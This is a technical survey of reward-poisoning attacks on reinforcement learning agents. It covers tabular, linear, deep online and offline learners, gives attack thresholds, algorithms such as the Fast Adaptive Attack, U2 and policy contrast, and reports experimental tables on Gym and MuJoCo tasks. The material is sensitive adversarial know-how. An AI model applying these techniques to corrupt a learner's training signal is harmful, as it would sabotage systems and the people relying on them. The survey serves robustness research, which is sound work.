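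The attacker has other options if it can also change the rewards for the target actions. The table compares three forgeries that give the two actions equal returns. The figures come from comparing returns at γ = 0.9, not from a published source.

| Forgery | Change to each affected reward | Cost per step once the agent stays at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the reward for going right from A | 1.458 | 0 |
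| Raise the reward for hitting the wall | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Raise the reward for the wall and lower it for all four steps right | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Raising the reward for the wall takes a tenth of the change because the agent collects that reward on every step, so the effect of the bias grows with the horizon. The third forgery has the smallest maximum change because it spreads the change over five rewards. It would be the best of the three for a stored dataset with a limit on each change, but a poor choice against an agent that is still learning, because the attacker would have to keep altering rewards indefinitely.

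Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost of any successful attack, which grows with the largest gain from a single deviation. Changing the transition rules as well can greatly reduce this cost, especially if some states are worth far more than others, because the attacker can redirect unwanted actions to the worst states. They tested the attacks on a four-state chain and a nine-state navigation task. Attacks on the rewards succeeded for every margin they tried, but in the chain no attack on the transition rules alone could achieve a margin above 0.75. The conference version of the paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), treats the two kinds of attack separately.

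For a chain of 100 states, computing the attack on rewards took 0.61 seconds, while computing an approximate solution to the combined attack took 273 seconds.

### Paying only for deviations

Rakhsha and colleagues also consider an agent that learns as it acts, and add up the attacker's changes over time. Their attacker leaves the rewards for the target actions untouched and lowers the rewards for all other actions, so it changes a reward only when the agent deviates from the target policy.

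A no-regret learner rarely deviates from the target policy, because the forged rewards make that policy best by a margin ε and each deviation adds to the learner's regret. Apart from a fixed extra term, the expected number of deviations is at most the regret divided by ε. With a margin of 0.1 and a regret of 1,000 over a million steps, for example, the agent deviates on at most about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the total. The attacker's average cost per step falls at the same rate as the share of steps on which the agent deviates.

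A learner that finds the best policy quickly takes less tampering to attack, because it finds the best policy under the forged rewards just as quickly. The attacker needs to know only that the agent learns well, not which algorithm it uses.

In simulations, Rakhsha and colleagues attacked UCRL, a no-regret algorithm, and a Q-learning agent. Against UCRL, the average cost and the share of deviations kept falling. Against Q-learning they levelled off, because the agent kept choosing random actions at a constant rate and those actions added to the attacker's cost. When the attacker also changed the rewards for target actions, its total cost grew in proportion to time, as the table would suggest.

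### How far an attacker can move Q-values

So far the attacker could change a single reward by any amount. Zhang and colleagues instead cap every change at Δ and ask when an attack on a Q-learning agent must fail. Their result covers adaptive attackers, whose forged rewards follow no fixed rule, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem doesn't apply directly.

The proof avoids this problem by comparing three copies of the agent's table. All three start the same and go through the same sequence of states and actions. The middle copy receives the forged rewards, the upper copy receives the true reward plus Δ on every step, and the lower copy receives the true reward minus Δ.

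Suppose every entry in the upper copy is at least as high as the matching entry in the middle copy. The next update averages the old entry with the reward plus the discounted best next entry. All three terms are at least as high in the upper copy, so the new entry is too. By induction, the upper copy never falls below the middle one. By the same argument, the lower copy never rises above the middle one.

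The upper and lower copies receive rewards that do follow a fixed rule, so the convergence theorem applies to them. Their Q-values differ from the true ones by at most Δ/(1 − γ), the usual effect of a constant bias. After enough steps, the attacked table therefore satisfies

$$\left|\,Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\,\right| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $Q^*$ is the true Q-value. The agent's exploration and learning rates must still meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions.

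Even an attacker who pushes one entry up and another down by this amount can't reverse their order if the action gap is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ). The agent therefore eventually learns the correct policy, whatever the attacker does, if Δ is below

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} \times (\text{smallest action gap in any state}).$$

A second threshold, Δ₂, uses the largest gap that the target policy requires the attacker to reverse. If the attacker's cap is below Δ₂, the attacker can't enforce the whole target policy, although it may still do damage. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to go left in both A (gap 0.146) and D (gap 0.38). The first threshold is then 0.05 × 0.146 ≈ 0.0073, and the second is 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019. With a cap of 0.01, the attacker will fail in D, but the theorem does not rule out success in A.

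Zhang and colleagues report a value of 0.0069 for both thresholds in their version of the game, where the target policy differs from the best one only in state A. This value is consistent with a game in which the last step also carries a 0.1 penalty, so reaching G gives 0.9 instead of 1 and the gap in A is 0.1385.

One suggested defense is to design rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but that helps only if the limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards stays the same.

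### A cap that always allows an attack

Zhang and colleagues also find a value of the cap above which an attack always exists. They choose the Q-values first, then work out which rewards produce them. In each state the target policy covers, they raise the true Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower those of the other actions by the same amount. This reverses the order of the actions if 2Δ/(1 + γ) is larger than the gap between their true Q-values.

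The forged reward for each move is then its new Q-value minus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. This step uses two results by Ma and colleagues. A full table of Q-values determines the rewards uniquely, and changing every Q-value by at most *c* changes the rewards by at most (1 + γ)*c*. With *c* equal to Δ/(1 + γ), no reward changes by more than Δ. The attack therefore stays within its cap and works whenever Δ is above

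$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2} \times (\text{largest gap the attacker must reverse}).$$

In the five-cell game, the upper threshold is 0.95 × 0.1385, or 0.132. Between 0.0069 and 0.132, neither theorem establishes whether an attack can succeed. When both thresholds depend on the same gap, as they do here, the upper one is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one. This ratio is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99, so the undecided range is very wide when γ is close to 1.

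The attack behind Δ₃ is non-adaptive and can be very slow. Zhang and colleagues ran it 1,000 times with a cap of 0.2 and counted the steps on which the agent's table did not yet give the target actions the highest values in every state. The average was about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a cap of 1 needed about 30.

### Why adaptive attacks are faster

The attacker can only teach the agent to hit the wall in A while the agent is in A. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the agent starts in D, next to the goal, and the target action in D is to move right, into the goal. Under a fixed forgery that makes the target policy optimal, the agent therefore learns to head for the goal, away from A, and reaches A only through random exploration.

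The agent's exploration rate gives an estimate of the delay this causes. The agent explores on 10% of its steps, choosing left or right with equal probability, so an agent that prefers right goes left on 5% of its steps. Getting from D to C takes 20 steps on average. From C, the agent usually moves back to D, so reaching B takes another 400 steps, and reaching A takes 7,620 more. The total is 8,040, which accounts for most of the 9,430 steps. Each extra cell multiplies the wait by about 19.

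An adaptive attacker can avoid the wait by teaching the agent a temporary policy. The attacker first makes left look better in D, C and B, so the agent goes to A, where it learns from the attacker to hit the wall. In later episodes the attacker restores the preference for going right, first in B and then in the cells nearer the goal. If the attacker restored the preference in B before the agent had learned to hit the wall in A, the agent could reach A only by chance.

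Zhang and colleagues call this the Fast Adaptive Attack. At each step, the attacker calculates the smallest change that will put the entry being updated above or below the competing entries, depending on the current plan. The update multiplies the reward by the learning rate α, so the attacker divides this change by α to find how much to alter the reward.

Suppose that the entries for left and right in A are −0.05 and 0, all entries in the other cells are 0, and the agent has just hit the wall. To raise the entry for left to 0.01, the attacker must add about 0.12 to the reward if the learning rate is 0.9, and about 6 if it is 0.01.

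The experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the theorems exclude because the squares of the learning rates then add up to infinity. Only the agent's exploration is random in the chain, so the argument with three tables should still hold. But the adaptive attack's speed depends on how fast the table changes, so an agent with a lower learning rate would be harder to turn around in 30 steps.

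The guarantee for the adaptive attack also comes with conditions. The cap must be high enough never to limit the attack, which in the chain means a cap of about 1, according to simulations. The bound on the number of steps contains the factor

$$\left(\frac{|A|}{\varepsilon_{\text{explore}}}\right)^{k},$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions, $\varepsilon_{\text{explore}}$ is the exploration rate and *k* is the number of states the target policy covers. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies this factor by 20. The attack is therefore provably fast only when the attacker cares about a few states. In practice it did better than the bound. On chains of 3 to 12 states, its cost grew in proportion to the number of states, while the cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew exponentially.

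### Attacks found by training

Besides the hand-written Fast Adaptive Attack, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. It observes the agent's latest move, the true reward and the agent's table, then chooses a change to the reward. It receives a penalty for each target action that the table doesn't yet prefer. When training started from the hand-written attack, the trained attacker forced the target policy in the five-cell game in only 13 steps at a cap of 1. Those 13 steps don't include training, which ran for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

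The trained attacks also worked at a cap of 0.1, below the threshold of 0.132, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that their thresholds are not tight. At this cap, the adaptive attacks no longer did better than the non-adaptive ones.

The non-adaptive attack's success at 0.1 may not last. The third forgery in the table has to change every affected reward by 0.108, or by 0.103 if the last step also carries a penalty of 0.1, and no fixed forgery can make the wall optimal with smaller changes. An agent that rarely visits A could take a long time to learn that the wall is not optimal, and the runs lasted only 100,000 steps.

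On a 10 × 10 grid, Zhang and colleagues tried two target policies, each covering a chain of cells. The hand-written attack always starts with the cell farthest from the agent's starting point. For the first policy, that cell was the beginning of the chain, so the target actions led the agent to the next cells, and training could hardly improve the attack. For the second, the farthest cell was in the middle of the chain, and the hand-written attack needed about 1,000 steps. Training that started from this attack found one that needed about 500.

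Training from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of the four experiments that compared the adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's random exploration missed some of the target states. The same training method works against deep learners, where the attacker observes the network's weights instead of a table.

### Attacking an unknown learner in an unknown task

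All these attackers know the task. But a seller who posts fake purchases to move up a shop's ranking doesn't know how the market behaves or which algorithm sets the ranking. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack for this case, called U2. It targets a series of learners that take turns at the same task, such as virtual assistants that each adapt to a different user. The attacker sees the states, actions and true rewards, and learns about the task from the first few learners so that it can attack the rest.

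To learn about the task, the attacker needs the learners to try every action in every state. So it replaces every reward with 0 or 1, with equal probability, whatever the learner did. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can't know that until it has tried them all.

The proof uses two other tasks that differ from the coin-flip task in the reward for one action in one state. The action gives slightly more reward in the first task, where every good policy uses it, and slightly less in the second, where no good policy does. If the learner rarely tries the action, its experience is much the same in both tasks, so it will choose the wrong policy in one of them. A learner that reliably finds good policies must therefore try the action often, even when the rewards are coin flips.

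From these trials the attacker estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, and the range of error around each. The range shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The attacker then uses the same formula as the white-box attack, but takes the highest plausible value for each deviation and the lowest plausible value for the target policy. The resulting change to the rewards works in every task consistent with the data. It is larger than necessary, so the attacker keeps exploring until the excess is below a chosen limit, *m*.

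With *L* learners of *T* steps each, the average cost per step has two parts. The exploration part shrinks roughly as (log *L*)/*L*. The attack part is at most

$$\left(\lVert \Delta^* \rVert_\infty + \lambda + m\right)\cdot\frac{\text{number of deviations}}{T},$$

where $\lVert \Delta^* \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change the white-box attacker would make and λ is the attacker's loss each time a learner deviates from the target policy. The white-box attack has the same bound without *m*, so ignorance costs little if there are enough learners.

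U2 requires no knowledge of the learner, but its bound holds only if the learner is very good. Each learner must almost always find a policy whose return falls short of the best by less than 0.35 times the visiting frequency of the least-visited state. In a task with 100 states, that frequency is at most 1%, so the learner must come within 0.0035 of the best return. With two actions per state, it must fail to do so less than once in 1,600 runs. A mediocre learner may not explore enough under coin-flip rewards to give the attacker the data it needs.

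### When rewards must stay within a range

U2 and the white-box attack it copies can lower a reward as far as necessary, even to values the task could never produce. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that if forged rewards can take any value, an attacker who changes only rewards can force any target policy on any learner with the best possible rate of regret. The total cost is of order √*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so over a million steps it is about 1,000 times some constant. If forged rewards must stay within a fixed range, changing rewards alone can't guarantee success.

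*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two steps per episode and calculates that the attacker's best achievable margin is −0.1. Even with the best choice of false rewards that leaves the target actions' rewards unchanged, the target action falls 0.1 short of a rival action somewhere in the task.

A simple example, not the one by Rangi and colleagues, shows how this can happen. All rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The agent starts in a hall with two doors, and choosing either door gives a reward of 0. The left door leads to room X or Y with equal probability, and the right door always leads to Y. Each room has only one action, which gives a reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y. The left door therefore has a value of 0.5 and the right door a value of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to choose left.

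The attacker cannot lower the reward for the right door because it is already 0, the lowest allowed value. Lowering the reward in Y would work, but an agent that obeys the attacker still visits Y in half of all episodes, so the attacker would have to keep changing rewards forever. Raising the reward for choosing left has the same problem. If negative rewards were allowed, a forged reward of −0.6 for the right door would reduce its value to 0.4, and the attacker would have to change the reward only when the agent chose that door.

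An attacker with an unlimited total budget could force any policy while keeping rewards within the range, by giving 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. But in this example, the range rules out an attack whose cost per step falls toward zero. The range also differs from Zhang and colleagues' cap on the size of each change. A cap of 1 would allow a reward of −0.6 for the right door, but a range from 0 to 1 would not.

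According to Rangi and colleagues, the limit does not apply to an attacker who can also replace the agent's actions before they take effect. Such an attacker can force any target policy at a total cost of order √*T*, without prior knowledge of the task.

### A test for whether a task is open to attack

An attacker can force some target policies with little reward poisoning, but not others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test that tells the two kinds apart in *linear Markov decision processes*. In these, *d* numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair. The expected reward at step *h* of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, φ(*s*,*a*)·θ*ₕ*, and the transition probabilities are a mixture of *d* fixed distributions, weighted by the same features. The Q-values are then also weighted sums of the features. The ordinary tabular setting is the special case in which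 each pair has its own feature.

Features can protect a task because they link the rewards of different actions. Suppose the features of an unwanted action are the average of those of two target actions. Its reward is always the average of their rewards, so an attacker working within the linear model can't lower it without changing the target actions' rewards. If the rewards were stored in a table instead, the attacker could change each one separately.

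Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task *attackable* if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the agent follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To test for this, they look for forged reward weights θ† that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \ & \epsilon \\
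\text{subject to}\ \ & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h \\
& \lVert \theta_h^\dagger \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint makes the target action better than any other by at least ε. The second keeps the true reward for every target action, so the attacker alters no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy reaches. The third limits the size of the forged weights to what the linear model allows, so the attacker cannot use arbitrarily large penalties. The problem is convex, so it can be solved efficiently with finitely many states and actions.

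The task is attackable if the largest margin is above 0, and otherwise it is *intrinsically robust*. If the margin is positive, the attacker uses the forged weights whenever the agent deviates from the chosen policy, and a no-regret learner soon stops deviating. To show that the task is robust otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues take a standard no-regret algorithm, LSVI-UCB, and show that if an attack that uses little poisoning succeeded against it, the learner's own estimates would supply forged weights with a positive margin, which the program has ruled out. Robustness in this sense means that at least one ordinary learner resists every such attack, but other learners may not.

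Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their test also recovers Zhang and colleagues' threshold Δ₃ if a cap on each change replaces the third constraint. An attack is guaranteed to be possible when the cap is above Δ₃, but it can also succeed below Δ₃, as some did at a cap of 0.1.

One proposed attack, for an attacker who doesn't know the task, has two stages. It first steers the learner towards the target policy while estimating the task, then penalises only deviations from that policy. Under a long list of conditions, including a particular type of learner, its total cost grows as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of episodes. If this attack fails to find a suitable forgery, a different attack might still succeed.

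### The test on three control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on three simulated control tasks. In Mountain-Car, the agent is meant to drive up a hill, and the target policy climbed the opposite one. In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional robot is meant to run forwards, and the target policy made it run backwards. In Pendulum, the agent is meant to balance a pendulum upright, and the target policy held it horizontal.

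None of these tasks is linear, so they used CTRL, a method that learns features that make each task approximately linear. CTRL involves chance, so each run gives different features, and the same task can come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust cases and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: target reached | Predicted robust: target not reached |
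|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

They also found that the attacker's total cost levelled off over time in all the cases predicted vulnerable, and did not level off in 92 to 95% of those predicted robust.

The predictions were much better than chance, but they concern the learned linear versions of the tasks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn in their theoretical section that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task, although their conclusion describes the results as predicting success in the original environments. Whether a task is labeled robust or vulnerable depends on the features a run learns, so neither label applies to Half-Cheetah itself. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the theorem rules out every low-cost attack when it labels a task robust, and the experiments could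 try only a few.

Some of the attacks that appeared to fail may have produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested whether an agent had learned the target policy by comparing its neural network's weights with those of a network that already followed that policy. Networks with nearly identical weights usually behave alike, but networks with very different weights can too, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order.

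## Experiments: forged reward values in simulated games and control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replaced each control task with a linear approximation so that their theorem would apply to it. Most researchers who attack neural networks have no such theorem. A simulated robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, so there are infinitely many states, and researchers can't use a formula that calculates a separate reward change for each state and action. They have to forge some rewards and see what the agent learns.

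Most of the tasks come from two standard collections of simulations, Gym and MuJoCo. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Acrobot, it swings up a two-part arm, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer are simple robots that, like Half-Cheetah, earn reward for moving forwards.

### Choosing which updates to poison

Most work before 2020 assumed that the attacker knew the task in full. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) dropped that assumption in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* and attacked four policy-gradient learners, including PPO. Their attacker does not know how the task works and cannot try it out, but can intercept the record of each batch of play before the learner uses it.

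The attacker can poison only a limited number of updates, and the root-mean-square change to the rewards in a batch is capped. With a cap of 1 and a batch of 1,000 rewards, the attacker can change every reward by 1, or a single reward by about 32.

The attacker tests each batch on a copy of the learner. First it runs the learner's update on the copy with the true rewards. Then it searches for the most harmful forgery by nudging each reward in turn, rerunning the update and estimating how much the resulting policy would earn. It makes this estimate with its own value network, trained on the true rewards. Finally, it compares the policies that the true and forged rewards would produce. If it has 30 poisonings left for the next 100 updates, it sends the forged rewards only when the difference between the two policies is among the largest 30% so far.

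Sun and colleagues tested their attack on five tasks, averaging ten runs for each experiment. The attack reduced the agent's reward more than random changes of the same size did. In almost all cases, it also reduced reward more than an attack that chose its forgeries in the same way but sent them at random times. The random changes sometimes helped the agent, because a forgery that makes it choose a worse action now can lead it to a part of the task where it earns more later. The full attack can misfire in the same way, because it minimises the value of the next policy and does not plan beyond that.

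Sun and colleagues found that both attacks worked, but an attacker who could read the learner's weights did more damage than one who knew only the algorithm and had to train a copy of the learner. They also taught agents in CartPole and LunarLander to go right in every situation.

### Forcing bad behaviour with a fixed rule

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this attacker must know the learning algorithm and needs more computing power than the learner. It also cannot attack a learner that updates after every step, because the learner has already used the earlier rewards by the time a batch is complete. Their attacker knows only which states and actions are possible, and keeps no record of what it has seen.

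This attacker chooses a forged reward rule at the start and never changes it. The agent therefore faces an unchanging task with different rewards, which a competent learner should solve. Xu and colleagues assume that the learner ends up with a nearly optimal policy for this task and takes nearly optimal actions on most steps along the way. Theorists can prove something similar for no-regret learners, but they have to assume it for deep learners.

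The experiments tested two attack rules, both based on a policy that the attacker draws at random. Under *action evasion*, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the random policy's action, so the agent learns to avoid one arbitrary choice in every state. In a maze with a single way out, this is likely to rule out the correct turn at some junction, but in an open room the agent can take another route. Under *action inducing*, the attacker instead penalises every action that is not close to the random policy's, so the agent ends up copying that policy.

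Sun and colleagues argued that untargeted attacks are usually harder than targeted ones because the attacker must first find the worst policy. Action inducing avoids this problem because almost any random policy does badly in these tasks.

Under both rules, the attacker changes rewards only for actions that the agent is learning to give up, so it should need to forge few rewards. Xu and colleagues limited the size of each change, the total change per episode and the share of training steps with a forged reward. They attacked two kinds of deep Q-network on four tasks with a few discrete actions. They also attacked PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on four robots, where an action is a set of continuous forces. DDPG, TD3 and SAC each train one network to choose actions and at least one other to estimate Q-values from a replay buffer. SAC also adds a bonus for varied actions.

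For Hopper, each forged reward differed from the true one by 25, and training lasted 600,000 steps. The table gives the true return of the best policy the agent had at any point in training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, the average return was 3,496 for SAC and 3,502 for TD3.

| Share of steps with a forged reward | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
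| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 3,489 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 2,224 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 55 | 2,901 | 23 | 1,501 |

With evasion, forging 2% of the rewards stopped both learners from ever finding a policy that could hop. This measure can also understate the damage, because whoever trains the agent sees only the forged rewards and might not pick the policy with the best true return.

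The inducing attack did less harm at 2% than at 1%, but this may be chance because the runs varied a lot. Xu and colleagues report the spread between runs as a variance, but the figures look like standard deviations. A variance of 106 around an average of 3,468 would mean the ten runs were almost identical. If the figures are standard deviations, the one for the evasion attack against SAC at 1% was 1,134, so some agents probably collapsed while others learned fairly well.

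The evasion rule did much more damage than the inducing rule to DDPG in Half-Cheetah, but the inducing rule did more to a dueling deep Q-network in Mountain-Car. The attacks failed against the same kind of network in LunarLander, where Xu and colleagues suspect that their assumption about competent learners did not hold.

### Cruder forgeries

For comparison, Xu and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random moments, whatever the agent did. This had little effect on Hopper. In Half-Cheetah, with 1% of the rewards forged, it reduced the best return from 9,341 to 6,622 for DDPG and from 9,610 to 7,694 for TD3. These drops are surprising because every Half-Cheetah episode has the same length, so random changes of this kind shift every policy's expected return equally and leave the best policy unchanged. The drops must come from noise that disturbed learning or from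 chance differences between runs.

With a limit of 1% of the steps, flipping the sign of the rewards did about as little harm as the random changes. TD3 still reached 3,157 in Hopper, and both learners lost about a fifth of their return in Half-Cheetah. Flipping every reward would make the agent's best policy in the forged task the worst one in the true task, but the attacker has to keep forging rewards even when the agent does what the attacker wants, so it soon reaches the limit. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers had used sign-flipping to test a learner designed to withstand poisoning, and passing such a weak test can give a false sense of security.

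They also compared evasion with Sun and colleagues' attack on PPO in Swimmer, using Sun and colleagues' code and attack limits. The agent's average return during training was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under Sun and colleagues' attack and 14.75 under evasion. When the attacker based evasion on an expert policy instead of a random one, so that the agent learned to avoid the best actions, the return fell to −2.16. That version needs an expert policy for the task, which a black-box attacker would not have. Evasion took 136 seconds to compute, compared with 7,050 seconds for Sun and colleagues' attack. The test is narrow, though. PPO learned poorly in this code even without an attack, earning much less than the roughly 120 that good policies can earn in Swimmer.

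### Penalties that grow with distance

Xu and colleagues listed as a limitation that their attacks could not teach a chosen policy. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took up that problem with an attacker who again knows neither the algorithm nor how the task works. The attacker replaces the true reward $R(s,a)$ with

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta \cdot d\left(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\right),$$

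where $\pi^\dagger(s)$ is the target action in state *s* and *d* is the distance between the agent's action and the target action. If there are only a few discrete actions, *d* is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. If actions are continuous forces, *d* is the ordinary straight-line distance divided by the largest distance possible between two actions. With a Δ of 20, an action a quarter of the maximum distance away costs the agent 5, and an exact match costs nothing.

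The gradual penalty matters for continuous actions because the agent almost never hits the target action exactly. Xu and Singh compared it with a flat penalty for every action outside a certain radius of the target. With a small radius, nearly every action the agent tries gets the same penalty, so the agent can't tell which direction leads to the target. A large radius lets the agent settle on an action well away from the target. In their experiments, the flat penalty required more tampering with the rewards and left the agent further from the target.

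This is called the adaptive target attack, but it is non-adaptive in the usual sense because the penalty for a given action in a given state never changes.

Xu and Singh tested three kinds of target policy: random policies, experts that score as well as a good learner can, and policies halfway between. They measured the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions throughout training. Each penalty is Δ times the distance, so the attacker's average change to the reward per step is Δ times this average. "Cost" in the table is that average change as a percentage of the task's reward range per step. Xu and colleagues estimated this range in 2022 as the difference between the best and worst return in an episode, divided by the longest episode length. The percentages are calculated from the two papers' figures.

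| Task and learner | Random target: distance without and with attack | Cost | Expert target: distance without and with attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling deep Q-network | 0.68, 0.02 | 13% | 0.33, 0.09 | 56% |
| CartPole, dueling deep Q-network | 0.53, 0.11 | 55% | 0.44, 0.24 | 120% |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.42, 0.08 | 40% | 0.52, 0.21 | 105% |
| Walker2d, SAC | 0.31, 0.10 | 60% | 0.54, 0.30 | 180% |

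In Acrobot, the agent picked the random target policy's action on 98% of all training steps, including the early steps before it had learned anything. In Walker2d, the agent moved only part of the way towards the expert.

Expert policies were harder to teach than random ones, even though the true rewards also favour the expert's behaviour. One possible reason is that a Hopper following a random policy soon falls over, so the agent only has to learn the target actions for the few states near the start. An expert travels much further and meets many more states.

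Xu and Singh include high-scoring targets because an attacker might want a policy that performs well but has some unsafe behavior, which would be hard to notice. However, they did not build such behavior into their experts. They also trained the experts in the task itself, so an attacker who wanted to use one would need access to the task or a copy of it.

The attack's effects also lasted after its budget ran out. In Mountain-Car and Half-Cheetah, Xu and Singh stopped the attacker once the total change to the rewards reached a limit. By then the agent had learned most of the target actions and rarely tried anything else, so it took a long time to collect enough true rewards to unlearn them. A rival attack changed every reward because it also rewarded the target actions, so it used up its budget early and the agent recovered much sooner.

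Xu and Singh's attack did about as well as Sun and colleagues' attack and ran about 50 times faster in a test with PPO in Swimmer, where the target policy always chose the same action.

### Stored datasets

These attacks require an agent that is still acting, which Xu and Singh name as a limitation. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies attacks on agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm and must keep both the change to each entry and the total change within set limits.

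In the *policy contrast attack* of Xu and colleagues, the attacker finds a good policy and a bad policy that the dataset covers, then changes the rewards so that the bad one looks better. The dataset must cover both because an offline learner can only judge behaviour that the data contain. Suppose a dataset holds the trips of a careful driver and a reckless one. An attacker could lower the rewards where the recorded action matches the careful driver's choice and raise them where it matches the reckless driver's. A learner that picks the best-looking behaviour in the data would then copy the reckless driver. Xu and colleagues report that the attack worked against the leading offline algorithms on several datasets.

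In the work of Ma, Zhang and colleagues, the attacker who edited a dataset had to know how the learner would use it. The policy contrast attack works without this knowledge. It makes the agent perform badly, but the attacker cannot choose which policy the agent learns.

### Punishing success in a wireless network

Besides Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' tests, a recent experiment comes from wireless engineering. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, the agent manages a network whose unlicensed users share a frequency band with licensed ones. The agent sets the direction of the transmitter's beam and how a panel on a building reflects it. The reward is the total data rate of the unlicensed users, minus a penalty if the panel uses more energy than it has. The learner is SAC, and the results are averages over ten runs.

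The attacker changes the reward only when the agent does well, either flipping its sign or shrinking it. Shrinking only these rewards can change which policy looks best, whereas shrinking every reward by the same factor would not. For example, if the attacker halves a reward of 2 to 1 but leaves a mediocre reward of 1.5 unchanged, the better action looks worse.

The agent did better when the attacker's threshold was higher, because the attacker stepped in less often. At the highest threshold mentioned, 1.8, shrinking the rewards held the agent back more than flipping them. The paper's explanation is that shrinking consistently lowers the rewards and so keeps the agent from reinforcing good actions. Alternatively, a flipped reward may hurt the agent so much that it drops below the threshold, and the attacker then leaves it alone to recover. A shrunken reward does less damage at a time, so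 the attack may go on for longer. When the shrinking factor varied at random between 0.3 and 0.9, the agent did worse than with a fixed factor, and its results fluctuated more.

These comparisons need some caution because the paper describes the same curves as both the users' data rate and the agent's average reward. If the curves show rewards after the attacker has changed them, shrinking the rewards would lower the curves even if the network worked just as well.

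The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm. It cites Rakhsha and colleagues' U2 attack for this assumption, although U2 was designed for an attacker who knows neither. The rule itself requires much less knowledge, since an attacker who can see and change the rewards could apply it by tracking their recent average.

### Which learners were more fragile

The cleanest comparison is between SAC and TD3 in Hopper, where the task and the budgets were the same. TD3 did worse under both of Xu and colleagues' attacks at every budget from 0.5% upwards. With 1% of rewards forged by evasion, TD3's best policy earned 159 and SAC's earned 2,220. SAC's varied actions may have helped it, because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions collects more penalties and uses up the attacker's budget sooner. At 2%, both learners failed under evasion, so any protection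 SAC had was small.

It is much harder to say whether deep Q-networks are more fragile than policy-gradient methods. Wu and colleagues note that methods that learn values generally do best with discrete actions, while policy-based methods suit continuous ones. The experimenters matched learners to tasks accordingly, so a difference between Acrobot and Walker2d could be due to the task rather than the learner. The wireless study does compare SAC with TD3 and DDPG, but only without an attack.

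Differences between implementations of one algorithm may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Even without forged rewards, PPO performed worse in Sun and colleagues' code than in the implementation Xu and colleagues used elsewhere. A learner can also seem robust because it learns badly. The attacks that use a fixed rule depend on the learner finding the best policy for the forged rewards, and an agent that can't learn the true task may not learn the forged one either.

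### How large the budgets were

In the 2022 experiments, the attacker forged only 1% or 2% of the rewards, but each change was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the task's reward range per step. Xu and colleagues chose such large changes because smaller ones might not have influenced any learner.

They also say that they kept the total change in an episode below the difference between the best and worst return, but the limits they list for three tasks are not below that difference. The limit was 200 and the difference 100 in Mountain-Car, 500 and 400 in Acrobot, and 500 and 500 in CartPole. In the robot tasks, the limit was between half and two-thirds of the difference.

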